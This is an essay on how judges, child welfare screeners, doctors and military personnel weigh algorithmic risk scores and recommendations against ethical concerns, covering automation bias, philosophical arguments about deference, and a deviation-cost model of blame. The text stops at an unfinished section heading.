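# How People Weigh AI Recommendations Against Ethical Concerns in Safety Decisions

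## What a person decides when a machine has made a recommendation

Courts, child protection agencies, hospitals and armed forces use software that estimates a risk or proposes an action and leaves the final choice to a person. This software is usually called a decision-support system. The person may have ethical reasons to choose differently, meaning reasons based on someone's rights, welfare, wishes or fair treatment. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override. Lawyers, economists, psychologists, doctors and military researchers have all studied overrides, often with little contact between fields.

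Many of the systems called "AI" here use simple arithmetic. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most of the instruments in use appear to rely on older statistical methods, which assign weights to a few facts such as age and criminal history. Other systems are more complex, including some now used by armed forces that combine computer vision with data from many sensors. The person deciding whether to follow a recommendation faces much the same problem with both kinds of system.

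In a hypothetical case, a judge must decide whether to jail a defendant who is the only carer of a small child until trial. The court's system uses the charge and criminal record, has no field for dependants, and recommends detention. After seeing the recommendation, the judge estimates a 40% chance that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge must still decide whether that risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted of the charge and leaving a child without its parent.

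Real instruments also leave out dependants. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which draws on nine factors. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, lists them as age, whether the current charge is violent, pending charges, earlier convictions of several kinds, missed court dates and past incarceration. APPR therefore tells judges to look beyond the score, and its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* names family life among the circumstances they should take into account.

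### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The 40% is a prediction, an estimate of how likely an outcome is. Given enough cases, anyone can check predictions against events, since about forty of every hundred released defendants with a 40% risk should miss court or face a new arrest. "Detain" is a recommendation, which names an action. Data alone can't turn 40% into "detain". Somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the court takes the cautious action. A court with a threshold of 35% would detain this defendant and a court with a threshold of 50% would not, though both accept the same estimate. Raising the threshold jails fewer people who would have caused no trouble, but it also releases more people who will cause some. Choosing between those errors is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it, "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

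The PSA rates both the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and local officials decide what should follow from each pair of scores. Two American localities treat the same pair very differently. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a defendant with a 6 on both scales goes to a detention hearing. Under the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, that defendant is released with phone check-ins and a monthly office visit, even though the document lists only a 47% chance of staying arrest-free for people with the top new-arrest score. Part of the difference comes from the documents' different purposes. APPR wants detention kept off such charts because eligibility for detention is a question of law, and it wants judges to consult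 the chart only after they have decided on release. It also avoids the word "recommendation" and speaks of "presumptive" conditions. But officials still had to decide whether a chart should cover the choice between jail and release, because the score did not settle that.

Recommendations also affect people's decisions separately from predictions. Judges in Kentucky already knew whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk when, in June 2011, the state legislature added a recommendation to set no money bail for the low and moderate groups. The economist Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used that change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an account of that research, calls a recommendation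 a "normative mapping from prediction to action", meaning a judgment about what should be done given a prediction.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) model an official's decision as two steps. The official first estimates the risk, perhaps with a system's help, and then balances that estimate against everything else that matters, such as the harm that detention does. The second step uses the official's own estimate, even if it differs from the system's, because people act on the risk they perceive. In the bail case, the first step ends when the judge settles on 40%. The judge must still weigh that risk against the other considerations, even if the prediction improves.

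Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, had mixed views on whether a system should only predict risk and let the person decide when it is high enough to act. Some found a risk level alone hard to use because "medium risk" did not tell them whether to act. But they also wanted to stay free to ignore a recommendation they thought wrong, and worried about the legal consequences of having disagreed with one on the record.

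Some tools give a score that serves as a prediction at most values and, in effect, as a recommendation at the highest. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen reports of child maltreatment see a risk score from 1 to 20. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the score informs the workers' choice over most of that range, while a score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" investigation unless a supervisor follows an override procedure.

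### What "safety" means in each setting

In bail decisions, safety means that the released person commits no crime before trial. The PSA predicts arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime because many crimes go unreported and arrests rise and fall with police resources. It also predicts missed court dates, which may not endanger anyone. The judge has to weigh these risks against the defendant's liberty and the other effects of jail. Even a few days in jail can cause a person to lose a job, McKay notes, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

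Child protection tools also use a stand-in, which is whether a child will be removed from home. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), its tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. A similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, predicts removal within 24 months. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report that the top score of 20 in Douglas County meant a 35% chance of removal, while scores below 9 meant a chance of less than 5%. Even at the top score, most children were likely to stay at home. The competing value is the family, because an investigation intrudes on parents who may have done nothing wrong and can end in separation.

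In medicine, unlike in bail decisions, the person at risk is usually the person whose wishes count. Safety means protecting the patient from death, injury or decline, and the ethical difficulty arises when the patient would rather accept the danger than the treatment. Psychiatry is more like bail decisions, because a prediction that someone will harm themselves or others can lead to hospitalization against their will.

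In military targeting, "safety" can mean the safety of one's own troops or that of bystanders, and an act that protects one group may kill members of the other. The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a simple version of the task, in which respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to the enemy. Either mistake can lead to deaths, so neither answer is plainly the cautious one. By contrast, a judge worried about new crimes has a cautious option in detaining the defendant, as does a screener worried about a child in opening an investigation.

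### Four grounds for an override

Sometimes the facts behind the recommendation are wrong or incomplete. Kawakami and colleagues heard about a family in Allegheny County whose high score seemed to come mainly from the records of the child's father. The call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. Another family's score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the child. This information was not in any database, and the workers opened an investigation. In a bail case, a defendant's record might include a missed hearing that belongs to someone else with the same name. These disagreements should disappear once the system has the right data. However, a person's extra knowledge does not always improve the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges respond to informative details missing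 from the data, but also to noise such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

The child in the bail case gives the judge a different kind of reason to question the recommendation. Even if every input is accurate and the 40% is exactly right, the system was not built to weigh the child's welfare, which makes it an omitted consideration. Screeners in Allegheny County met a subtler form of this problem. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the score predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls such a mismatch a "construct gap" and notes that many children at risk never need to leave home, since other help can reduce the danger. The county chose to predict removal because it is a serious outcome and depends less on the quirks of individual workers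 than milder measures would.

In the same case without the child, the judge might agree that only the risk and the defendant's liberty matter, and that the risk is 40%, but still think 40% is too low to jail an unconvicted person. The judge then accepts the recommendation's aim but rejects its trade-off, and data alone cannot settle that dispute. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) compared a judge's decisions with PSA-based recommendations, using preliminary results from a randomized trial. The judge's decisions were better unless a bad outcome counted as much worse than a needlessly harsh decision. A reader who thinks one missed hearing is as bad as several unnecessary detentions could therefore prefer the recommendations based on the same estimates.

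Finally, the action may be forbidden whatever its benefits. If the law does not permit detention on this charge, a 90% risk justifies it no more than a 40% risk does. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, and a soldier may not shoot an enemy who has surrendered, however favourable the forecast. Raising the risk figure is a quick way to tell whether a judge believes detention is forbidden or just finds 40% too low, because in the second case the judge will accept detention at some higher figure.

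Disputed trade-offs and prohibitions that protect someone's rights are ethical grounds for overriding a recommendation. An omitted consideration is an ethical ground when it concerns someone's welfare, wishes or fair treatment, as in the child's case, but it can also be purely practical. One Allegheny supervisor closed a report with a middling score of 13 to avoid burdening the caseworkers. Wrong facts are not an ethical ground in this sense, even when the consequences are grave, because someone who shared every value built into the system would also override it if its facts were wrong.

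In practice the factual ground is hard to separate from the others, mainly because one fact can support more than one ground. A parent with sole care of a child may be less likely to flee, which would mean that 40% is too high. Detaining that parent also harms the child, whatever the percentage. A judge who writes "sole carer" on a form as the reason for release could mean either. The law can encourage judges to give the factual reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe bail data from courts where judges may consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and a judge there who was moved by the child's welfare would have good reason to present it as evidence about flight. People can also act on more than one ground at once. The workers who discounted the jailed father's records were correcting a fact, but they had also noticed that nothing else pointed to immediate danger, which was their own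 short-term concern. Researchers who see only final decisions cannot separate these grounds. A judge's release decision does not reveal the judge's estimate of the risk, because other aims may have shaped the decision. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

An override can also be harsher than the recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. Some of those judges may have had a defensible reason. A person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence scores very low on the PSA, and APPR notes that many jurisdictions add guidance for such defendants. Other judges may have been harsher than the policy they were meant to apply.

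### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the override rate

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes them as opposing phenomena, one leading people to comply too much and the other too little. They are opposites for any single piece of advice, but across many cases the same people can show both, accepting some bad advice and rejecting some good advice. Kahn and colleagues stress that the absence of one does not produce the other.

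A low override rate is not enough to show automation bias, nor a high one aversion, because the rate doesn't show which recommendations people overrode. Arithmetic from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this. Suppose that a system is right in two cases out of three and that people follow it in two cases out of three. In 90 yes-or-no cases, the system is right in 60 and wrong in 30, and people override it 30 times. With this same override rate of one third, every final decision is correct if the overrides fall on the 30 wrong answers, but only 30 decisions (33.3%) are correct if they fall on 30 of the right answers.

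Researchers therefore study appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Measuring it requires knowing both the person's decision before the advice arrived and the right answer, neither of which an override rate includes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where someone starts with a correct decision, receives wrong advice and changes the decision; if the person and the system agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system. Kahn and colleagues had both pieces of information. Their respondents classified each aircraft before seeing any advice, and the analysis used only rounds in which a careful look could confirm the answer. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice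 as algorithm aversion. Even so, they concede that someone who sticks to a first answer may be confident in it and not distrust the system.

In the bail case, there is no known correct answer to check the judge's decision against. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody will ever learn whether the defendant would have come to court. If the judge releases the defendant, who then misses a hearing, an analyst using the aircraft coding might count the release as algorithm aversion, since the system had warned of that risk. But this judge fully accepted the 40% estimate and released the defendant for the sake of the child. To distinguish that release from a reflexive distrust of machines, the analyst would need a record of the judge's own estimate of the risk and reason for departing from the recommendation.

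## Arguments about how much weight a recommendation deserves

The judge who released the sole carer accepted the system's 40% estimate but rejected its recommendation. Whether that was a mistake depends on what a recommendation is good evidence for. Two more hypothetical cases help to compare the answers philosophers and doctors have given. In the first, a patient with advanced cancer would rather have less pain than a longer life. A decision-support system ranks chemotherapy first because patients who have it live for a median of 14 months, compared with 9 months for those who have only palliative care. In the second, a hospital has fewer ventilators than patients who need them, and the triage score used to set the order of treatment puts a disabled patient last.

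### The argument for deference

The argument for following the system is that it is more accurate than the person on average and the person cannot tell when they are right to disagree with it, so overriding it makes outcomes worse.

Suppose the system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, a person working alone gets 70 right, and the two disagree in 30. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the system is right in 20 of those cases and the person in 10. Someone who always follows the system gets 80 right. Someone who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements gets 75 right on average. But a person who overrides it 12 times and is right in 8 of them gets 84. Overriding the system improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise. Court data support that premise for most judges, whose overrides reduce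 accuracy.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out a philosophical view called AI Preemptionism. On this view, some AI systems are so much better placed than their users to answer questions in a given field that their output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is that if a source has a track record of reliably outperforming you, adopting its answer gives you the best chance of being right, because mixing in your own judgement would make the answer less reliable.

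*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses two similar arguments by medical ethicists. Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors must agree with a superior system because they have a duty to form accurate beliefs, though they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. They say the dermatologist could reasonably defer to the algorithm, because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

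Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superhuman accuracy are often inflated, but this objection weakens as systems improve. They illustrate a better objection with an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather monitor the patient without treatment. The doctor can see that the patient is stable, and has heard about the patient's earlier bad experiences with these drugs. The case casts doubt on the second premise, because someone who knows a relevant fact that the system lacks has some basis for identifying the disagreements in which the system is wrong. A defender of deference can answer that people feel just as confident about facts that turn out not to matter, and that only a tally of past overrides would show which kinds of fact help.

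### Accuracy about what?

Even if both premises are true, they support deference only about the outcome that the system predicts. In the bail case, let *p* be the risk that the defendant misses court or faces a new arrest, *L* the badness of that outcome, and *H* the harm of detention. On a simple weighing, the judge should detain when *p* × *L* is greater than *H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/*L*. If officials think that jailing an ordinary defendant is 35% as bad as the outcome they want to prevent, their threshold is 35%, and a defendant with a 40% risk goes to jail. If the harm to the child raises *H* to 50% of *L*, the threshold for this defendant becomes 50%, and the weighing favours release even if the 40% estimate is perfectly accurate.

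The cancer patient's doctor may likewise have no reason to doubt the figures of 14 and 9 months. But chemotherapy should rank first only if five more months matter more than the additional pain, and a good record of predicting survival is not evidence that they do. The predictions still deserve weight because the patient may be wrong about how much time the treatment would add, and a preference based on that mistake could change once the doctor explains the numbers.

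In the triage case, how much weight the recommendation deserves depends largely on why the patient came last. The score may treat an inability to speak as a sign of failing brain function, when this patient could not speak before falling ill. A clinician who knows that has found a factual error. Or the estimate may be correct, in which case moving the patient up means that someone with a better chance of survival may die. The score may also count a year of life with a disability as worth less than other years, a judgement that accurate survival estimates cannot justify.

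Defenders of deference reply that "ethical" overrides can conceal bias. When a defendant is released, a prediction can be checked against what happens, but no outcome can test a judge's claim that a child's welfare outweighed the risk. A judge who sympathises more with some parents than with others can release the first group for the children's sake and detain the second, and may sincerely believe that the children explain the difference. A system that leaves children out of its calculation at least does so for every parent. Someone could therefore think that the child's welfare matters and still want to forbid judges from acting on it, because judges will use the power unfairly.

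That is a good argument for checking overrides, but a weaker one for banning them. A court can check whether a judge releases sole carers from different groups at similar rates when their risks and charges are similar. It can also make sole care of a child a factor in its rules, so that every sole carer benefits. A ban would itself be a moral position, because it would make every judge act as if the child's welfare did not matter.

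### Raz on authority and counting reasons twice

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of authority. In his account, when two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator should decide based on the reasons that already apply to the two people. They should then let the decision replace those reasons rather than weigh it alongside them, because it already reflects them. Raz thought this kind of authority is normally justified when following its directives helps people act on the reasons that apply to them better than their own judgment would.

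*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains that such a directive gives both a reason to act and a reason to set aside the opposing reasons it covers. The paper also distinguishes practical authority from epistemic authority, which provides reasons for belief but not for action. A risk tool with an excellent record might be an epistemic authority on missed court dates. The judge would then have good reason to believe the 40% figure, but that alone would not be a reason to detain anyone.

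Raz's account also rules out counting a reason twice. Suppose the system's estimate was 40% partly because the defendant had missed two hearings. A judge who raises the figure to 50% because of the missed hearings has counted them twice. Values can be counted twice too. If officials chose a threshold of 35% instead of 20% because jail harms everyone in it, a judge who makes a further allowance for that general harm has counted it twice. The child's welfare went into neither the estimate nor the threshold, so a judge who considers it counts it only once.

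Checking a list of inputs is not enough when a fact supports two grounds, as sole care does. If an instrument already lowers its estimate for sole carers, the judge should not lower it again, but can still count the harm to the child. The judge therefore needs to know what the instrument used each fact for. The PSA's nine factors are public, so a judge can often work this out. Doctors may not be able to do the same. Pozzi and colleagues note that the more kinds of evidence a system processes, the harder it is for a doctor to tell which factors shaped its recommendation.

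Raz did not think a directive must replace every reason. The legal philosopher Michael Steven Green makes this point in the comments on *Authorities that Perform a "Partial Service"* (2007), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. Green imagines a doctor who orders a drug and means the order to sum up only the medical reasons. The patient should then weigh the order against reasons it leaves out, such as a religious prohibition. The cancer patient can treat the system's ranking the same way. It may sum up the evidence about survival, but it doesn't cover the pain, so the patient still has to weigh the two.

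But an omission can also be deliberate. The post itself, by Brian Leiter and Mark Greenberg, describes an authority that tells people to act on two considerations and ignore eight others that would lead them astray. Suppose a hospital keeps doctors' impressions of patients' quality of life out of its triage score because it thinks doctors underrate the lives of disabled people. A doctor who brings those impressions back in as an "omitted consideration" defeats the purpose. The PSA's omission of dependants is different, because APPR wants judges to consider family life anyway. So before correcting for an omission, a person should find out whether someone entitled to decide the matter had a reason for it.

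Some of Raz's critics doubt that a person has authority over others just because they would do better by following that person. A saver might always do well to follow a brilliant financial adviser, but the adviser has no right to give the saver orders. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) similarly distinguishes justifying a decision as permissible from showing that the right people made it by a proper procedure. A follower of Raz could answer that the authority belongs to the institution that adopts the system. In Kentucky, for example, the bail recommendations came from a rule that the legislature had passed. But a judge who defers for this reason is deferring to the legislature, and how far its rule binds the judge depends on how much discretion the law leaves to judges.

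### Moral testimony

The person who receives a recommendation may not understand the moral judgement it contains. Philosophers have debated a similar problem, which they call moral testimony. Most people would take a stranger's word for when a train leaves, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills allows that a friend's word might give someone moral knowledge, but argues that it usually doesn't give them moral understanding. A person with moral understanding grasps why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to work out the answer in similar cases. Without this understanding, people cannot justify their actions to those affected, and they may do the right thing without acting for the reasons that make it right. Hills does not object to moral advice, provided that the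 person thinks it through and doesn't simply adopt the conclusion.

Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), replies that people often have good reason to rely on others' moral judgement, for instance when they suspect their own interests have biased them. David Enoch makes a more pointed objection in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). If an adviser is more likely than I am to be right, and my mistake would wrong somebody else, then insisting on my own judgement exposes that person to a greater risk of being wronged. He considers my wish to understand a poor excuse for doing so.

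A doctor might follow the triage ranking without knowing why the disabled patient came last. Enoch's argument favours doing so if the ranking is more likely to be just than the doctor's own choice. Hills can answer that the patient's family is owed an explanation, so the doctor's understanding matters to others as well. I think this is Hills's best reply, but a family might still prefer a just decision explained badly to an unjust one explained well.

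Enoch's argument depends on evidence that the adviser is more reliable about the moral question, and accurate survival forecasts are not evidence of that. There may be better evidence that the people who wrote the ranking rule are more reliable. A panel that spent months on the rule and heard from disabled patients could well have reached a fairer view than one exhausted doctor at night, and the doctor can ask for the panel's reasons. Enoch's argument has much less support in the cancer case, because the risk falls mainly on the patient, who also knows better than anyone how much the pain matters.

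### Values built into treatment rankings

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, built an argument about medical AI around the cancer patient's problem. The example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was trained by oncologists at a New York cancer centre. It sorted treatments into green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended, and ranked them using statistics on disease-free survival. McDougall describes this as a choice to maximise lifespan for every patient, whatever they wanted. Some patients with a terminal illness choose more chemotherapy and others choose palliative care, so a ranking that ignores this difference will suit some of them badly. It may also hide that there was a value choice to make, so that doctor and patient believe the computer has found the right answer.

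One objection is that the doctor can show the patient the list, go through the side effects (which Watson also displayed) and ask what the patient wants. Giving advice based on evidence is different from making the decision, and doctors gave such advice long before they had computers. McDougall anticipates this objection and replies that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. If they enter only as a reaction to a finished ranking, the patient has to argue for moving away from the green option.

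McDougall's argument is conceptual, and only evidence could show how much the order of a list influences patients. But the proposed remedy, "value-flexible" AI, has merit even if the influence is small. Such a system would first ask about the patient's goals and then rank the treatments to fit them, so the patient who fears pain more than death might see palliative care at the top. If the ranking already reflects the patient's wish to avoid pain, a doctor who moves palliative care further up for the same reason counts that wish twice. The doctor also has to check that the recorded goals are current, because priorities can change during an illness.

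Value flexibility does not help much in allocating the ventilators. All the patients may want to live, and the hospital cannot rank them separately by each one's values, so someone has to choose a single rule for all of them. McDougall's argument is strongest where the person affected is also the person entitled to decide.

### When physician and machine disagree

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask what a doctor should do when an AI system produces a different diagnosis. They begin with disagreements between doctors. If a colleague of equal standing looks at the same evidence and disagrees, the doctor in charge should become less confident and may not dismiss the colleague's view without justification. The two can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree that they need more tests.

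Kempt and Nagel argue that a machine cannot take part in this exchange because it responds only to data, not to the doctor's arguments. Tools that highlight the features behind a diagnosis do not fix the problem, because the doctor has to interpret those features using their own assumptions. The doctor must therefore either accept a diagnosis they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain where it went wrong. Language models have since weakened part of this argument, because they can answer objections with arguments of their own, though a fluent argument may still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

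Kempt and Nagel's solution is the "rule of disagreement", which requires a second physician's opinion only when the system contradicts the doctor's diagnosis. A doctor who sees the system's answer first could work backwards to a matching diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge this danger in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short summary of their proposal, and suggest systems that respond only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

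Supporters of deference would ask why a second doctor should settle the matter if the machine is more accurate than either doctor. Doctors already use drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and a doctor who follows a certified system seems less blameworthy when it errs. Kempt and Nagel answer that accuracy can decide a disagreement in favour of one side, but resolving it takes reasons. The doctor must still make a diagnosis, or nobody would be responsible for a mistake. They compare the machine to a colleague who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They say the first doctor could not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The comparison supports a further check, but it doesn't show that the colleague's record should count for little, and most patients would presumably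 want the doctor to take it very seriously.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the rule because they think agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does. A doctor and a machine can agree by coincidence or for different reasons, and both can be wrong. If every case therefore needs a second physician, AI will save no time, which they regard as a possible reason to reject the rule. The earlier example suggests a defence of Kempt and Nagel. The person and the system agreed in 70 cases and were both wrong in 10 of them (about 14%), while the person was wrong in two-thirds of the 30 disagreements. If second opinions are scarce, they are better used on disagreements, though the 10 shared errors would go unnoticed.

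The rule works less well for treatment than for diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues return to the patient with the clot, who may need treatment before a second doctor can be found. That doctor might also propose yet another treatment. They argue that the right response depends on whether the doctor and the system disagree because of different evidence, different weighting of the same evidence or different values. In the clot case both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding, and the doctor might reasonably settle on a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for such disagreements. Their position suits the variety of cases, but it gives a doctor in a hurry little guidance and preserves the discretion that supporters of deference distrust.

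A second oncologist could confirm the 14 and 9 months for the cancer patient, but only the patient can say how much the pain matters. In the triage case, a second doctor might notice that a long-standing disability had been scored as acute illness. But if the problem is a low opinion of disabled people's lives, the second doctor may well share that opinion.

### Weighing and constraints

So far, the child's welfare and the patient's pain have been considerations that enough benefit on the other side can outweigh. What philosophers call constraints are prohibitions that hold whatever the benefits. Debates about restraint in war depend on the same distinction.

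A programmer can build a right into a system as a penalty or as a constraint. Suppose the system scores each option by its expected benefit and subtracts 10 points if the option violates someone's rights. An option that violates a right will still score highest if its expected benefit exceeds that of the best option that doesn't by more than 10 points. A larger penalty makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. To treat the right as a constraint, the system has to remove any option that violates it before comparing the rest.

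The cancer patient's preference for less pain can be weighed against the extra life that chemotherapy might bring. The patient might accept more pain if the treatment offered two more years instead of five more months. But once a competent and informed patient refuses chemotherapy, the doctor may not give it, however much extra life the system predicts. The doctor may still explain the prediction and ask the patient to reconsider.

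In triage, the constraint usually applies to the reason for a ranking. A hospital must not put patients last because they are disabled, but a disabled patient may come last because of a severe infection that would put anyone last. The difficult case is a disability that lowers the chance of survival. People who favour weighing argue that ignoring this would harm other patients. If a hospital gives ten ventilators to people with a 30% chance of survival instead of people with a 60% chance, it should expect three more deaths. Their opponents answer that the disabled patient has just as much to lose, and that a rule which always favours the better odds takes treatment away from someone who was already disadvantaged. Some would hold a lottery, at least when the chances of survival are close.

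It seems perverse to respect a constraint when the result is a catastrophe, so many philosophers accept constraints that give way when the stakes are high enough. Such constraints resemble very heavy weights but differ in practice, because below the catastrophic level a somewhat larger benefit does nothing to justify the forbidden act. A doctor therefore cannot treat a patient by force just because a new model predicts a few more months of life.

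Designers can build some constraints into a system, by leaving disability out of a triage score or by removing detention from the options where the law forbids it. They then need to check for proxies, since facts such as earlier hospital stays can still lower disabled patients' scores. Other constraints arise too late to build in. A patient can refuse chemotherapy after the system has produced its ranking, and the doctor has to act on the refusal.

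## How the expectation of blame changes the decision

The arguments for and against deference assume the judge only wants to get the decision right, but judges also have to think about how the decision could affect them. If the judge releases the sole carer, who then hurts someone, reporters can point out that the court's own software recommended detention. The judge can avoid that criticism by detaining the defendant.

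McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this worry mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They assume that when people go against a recommendation and are wrong, they expect a penalty, or deviation cost, on top of the harm the mistake does.

### How a deviation cost lowers the threshold

The model offers a cautious action and a risky one, which in a bail case are detention and release. Needless caution, meaning jail for someone who would have caused no trouble, costs c_I. A harmful risk, meaning the release of someone who then misses court or commits a new crime, costs c_II. Correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the estimated chance of trouble, release has an expected cost of *p* × c_II and detention has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_I. The judge should therefore release the defendant when

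*p* ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II).

Unlike the simpler rule in the previous section, this one counts detention as a harm only to defendants who would have caused no trouble.

Now suppose that the system recommends detention, and that the judge expects a penalty of D if a released defendant causes trouble. The expected cost of release rises to *p* × (c_II + D), and the threshold falls to

c_I / (c_I + c_II + D).

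As D grows, the judge releases people against the recommendation only when almost certain that they will cause no trouble. Only the judge bears D. A victim's loss is the same whether or not the judge ignored the recommendation, so the extra detentions protect the judge without reducing anyone's losses.

A recommendation can therefore influence the judge in two ways. It may contain information that changes *p*, which is a good reason to consider it. The judge in the bail case had already used that information to arrive at 40%. D then increases the recommendation's influence by lowering the threshold. This resembles the double counting that Raz warned against, except that the judge is acting out of self-protection and makes no mistake in reasoning.

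### The sole carer again, with numbers

Let c_I be 1 and c_II be 3, so that a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention. The threshold is then 1/4, so a 40% risk means detention. McLaughlin and Spiess's model has no term for people outside the case, so the child is added here as an illustration. Detention causes the child a harm of 1, whatever the defendant would have done if released. The judge expects a deviation cost of 2.

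| What the judge counts | Expected cost of release at 40% | Expected cost of detention at 40% | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of mistake | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1/4 = 0.25 | Detain |
| Also the harm to the child | 1.2 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 | Release |
| Also a deviation cost of 2 | 0.4 × (3 + 2) = 2.0 | 1.6 | 2/6 = 0.33 | Detain |

The judge in the last row accepts the same estimate as the judge in the second row and cares as much about the child. For everyone except the judge, detention is the worse choice, at 1.6 against 1.2. An observer who saw only the final decision might wrongly attribute it to automation bias or to indifference towards the child.

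With a deviation cost, ethical concerns must be stronger to change a judge's decision. At a 40% risk and without D, a harm to the child of 0.6 is enough to justify release, but with a D of 2, the harm has to reach 1.4. Judges under this pressure will still release a parent when the harm to the child is extreme, but they will stop acting on moderate harms.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat loss that a person incurs for every departure from the recommendation, whether or not anything goes wrong, such as the time it takes to write a justification. In the sole carer's case, any flat loss above 0.4, the difference between 1.6 and 1.2, leads to detention. Someone facing a flat loss may follow a recommendation that they know to be wrong, but a judge who is certain that the defendant will behave expects no loss from the penalty D.

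### Where the penalty might come from

McLaughlin and Spiess give an institutional explanation and a psychological one. The institutional explanation is that bad outcomes attract scrutiny. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is easier if the hospital's system recommended the treatment. People who review a judge's reasoning are supposed to ignore the outcome, but knowing it may influence their judgement.

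Scrutiny of this kind falls mostly on risks that turn out badly. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant will probably never learn of the mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect a larger penalty for wrongly ignoring advice to be cautious than for wrongly ignoring advice to take a risk. This would fit the evidence that American judges frequently override recommendations to release. The model can also include a penalty for needless caution, which raises the threshold. In the bail case without the child, a penalty of 2 for wrongly detaining someone against a recommendation to release would raise it from 0.25 to 0.5.

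The psychological explanation comes from prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Suppose judges compare each outcome with what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation. A release that goes wrong then feels like a loss, and a release that goes well feels like a gain. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, the deviation cost is (λ − 1) × c_II. The D of 2 in the example corresponds to a λ of about 1.67. On this account, judges could have a deviation cost even if nobody else would blame them, so experiments on what outsiders think can test only the institutional explanation.

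A deviation cost is also different from a general fear of blame. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians worried about their legal position if they disagreed with a tool that flags suicide risk. But one thought a psychiatrist who simply trusted the tool would also be at fault if the patient died. A doctor who expects the same blame either way has a higher c_II and a D of zero. That doctor will be more cautious with every patient, including those the system classifies as safe, and removing the recommendations would not help.

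### Changing what the system recommends

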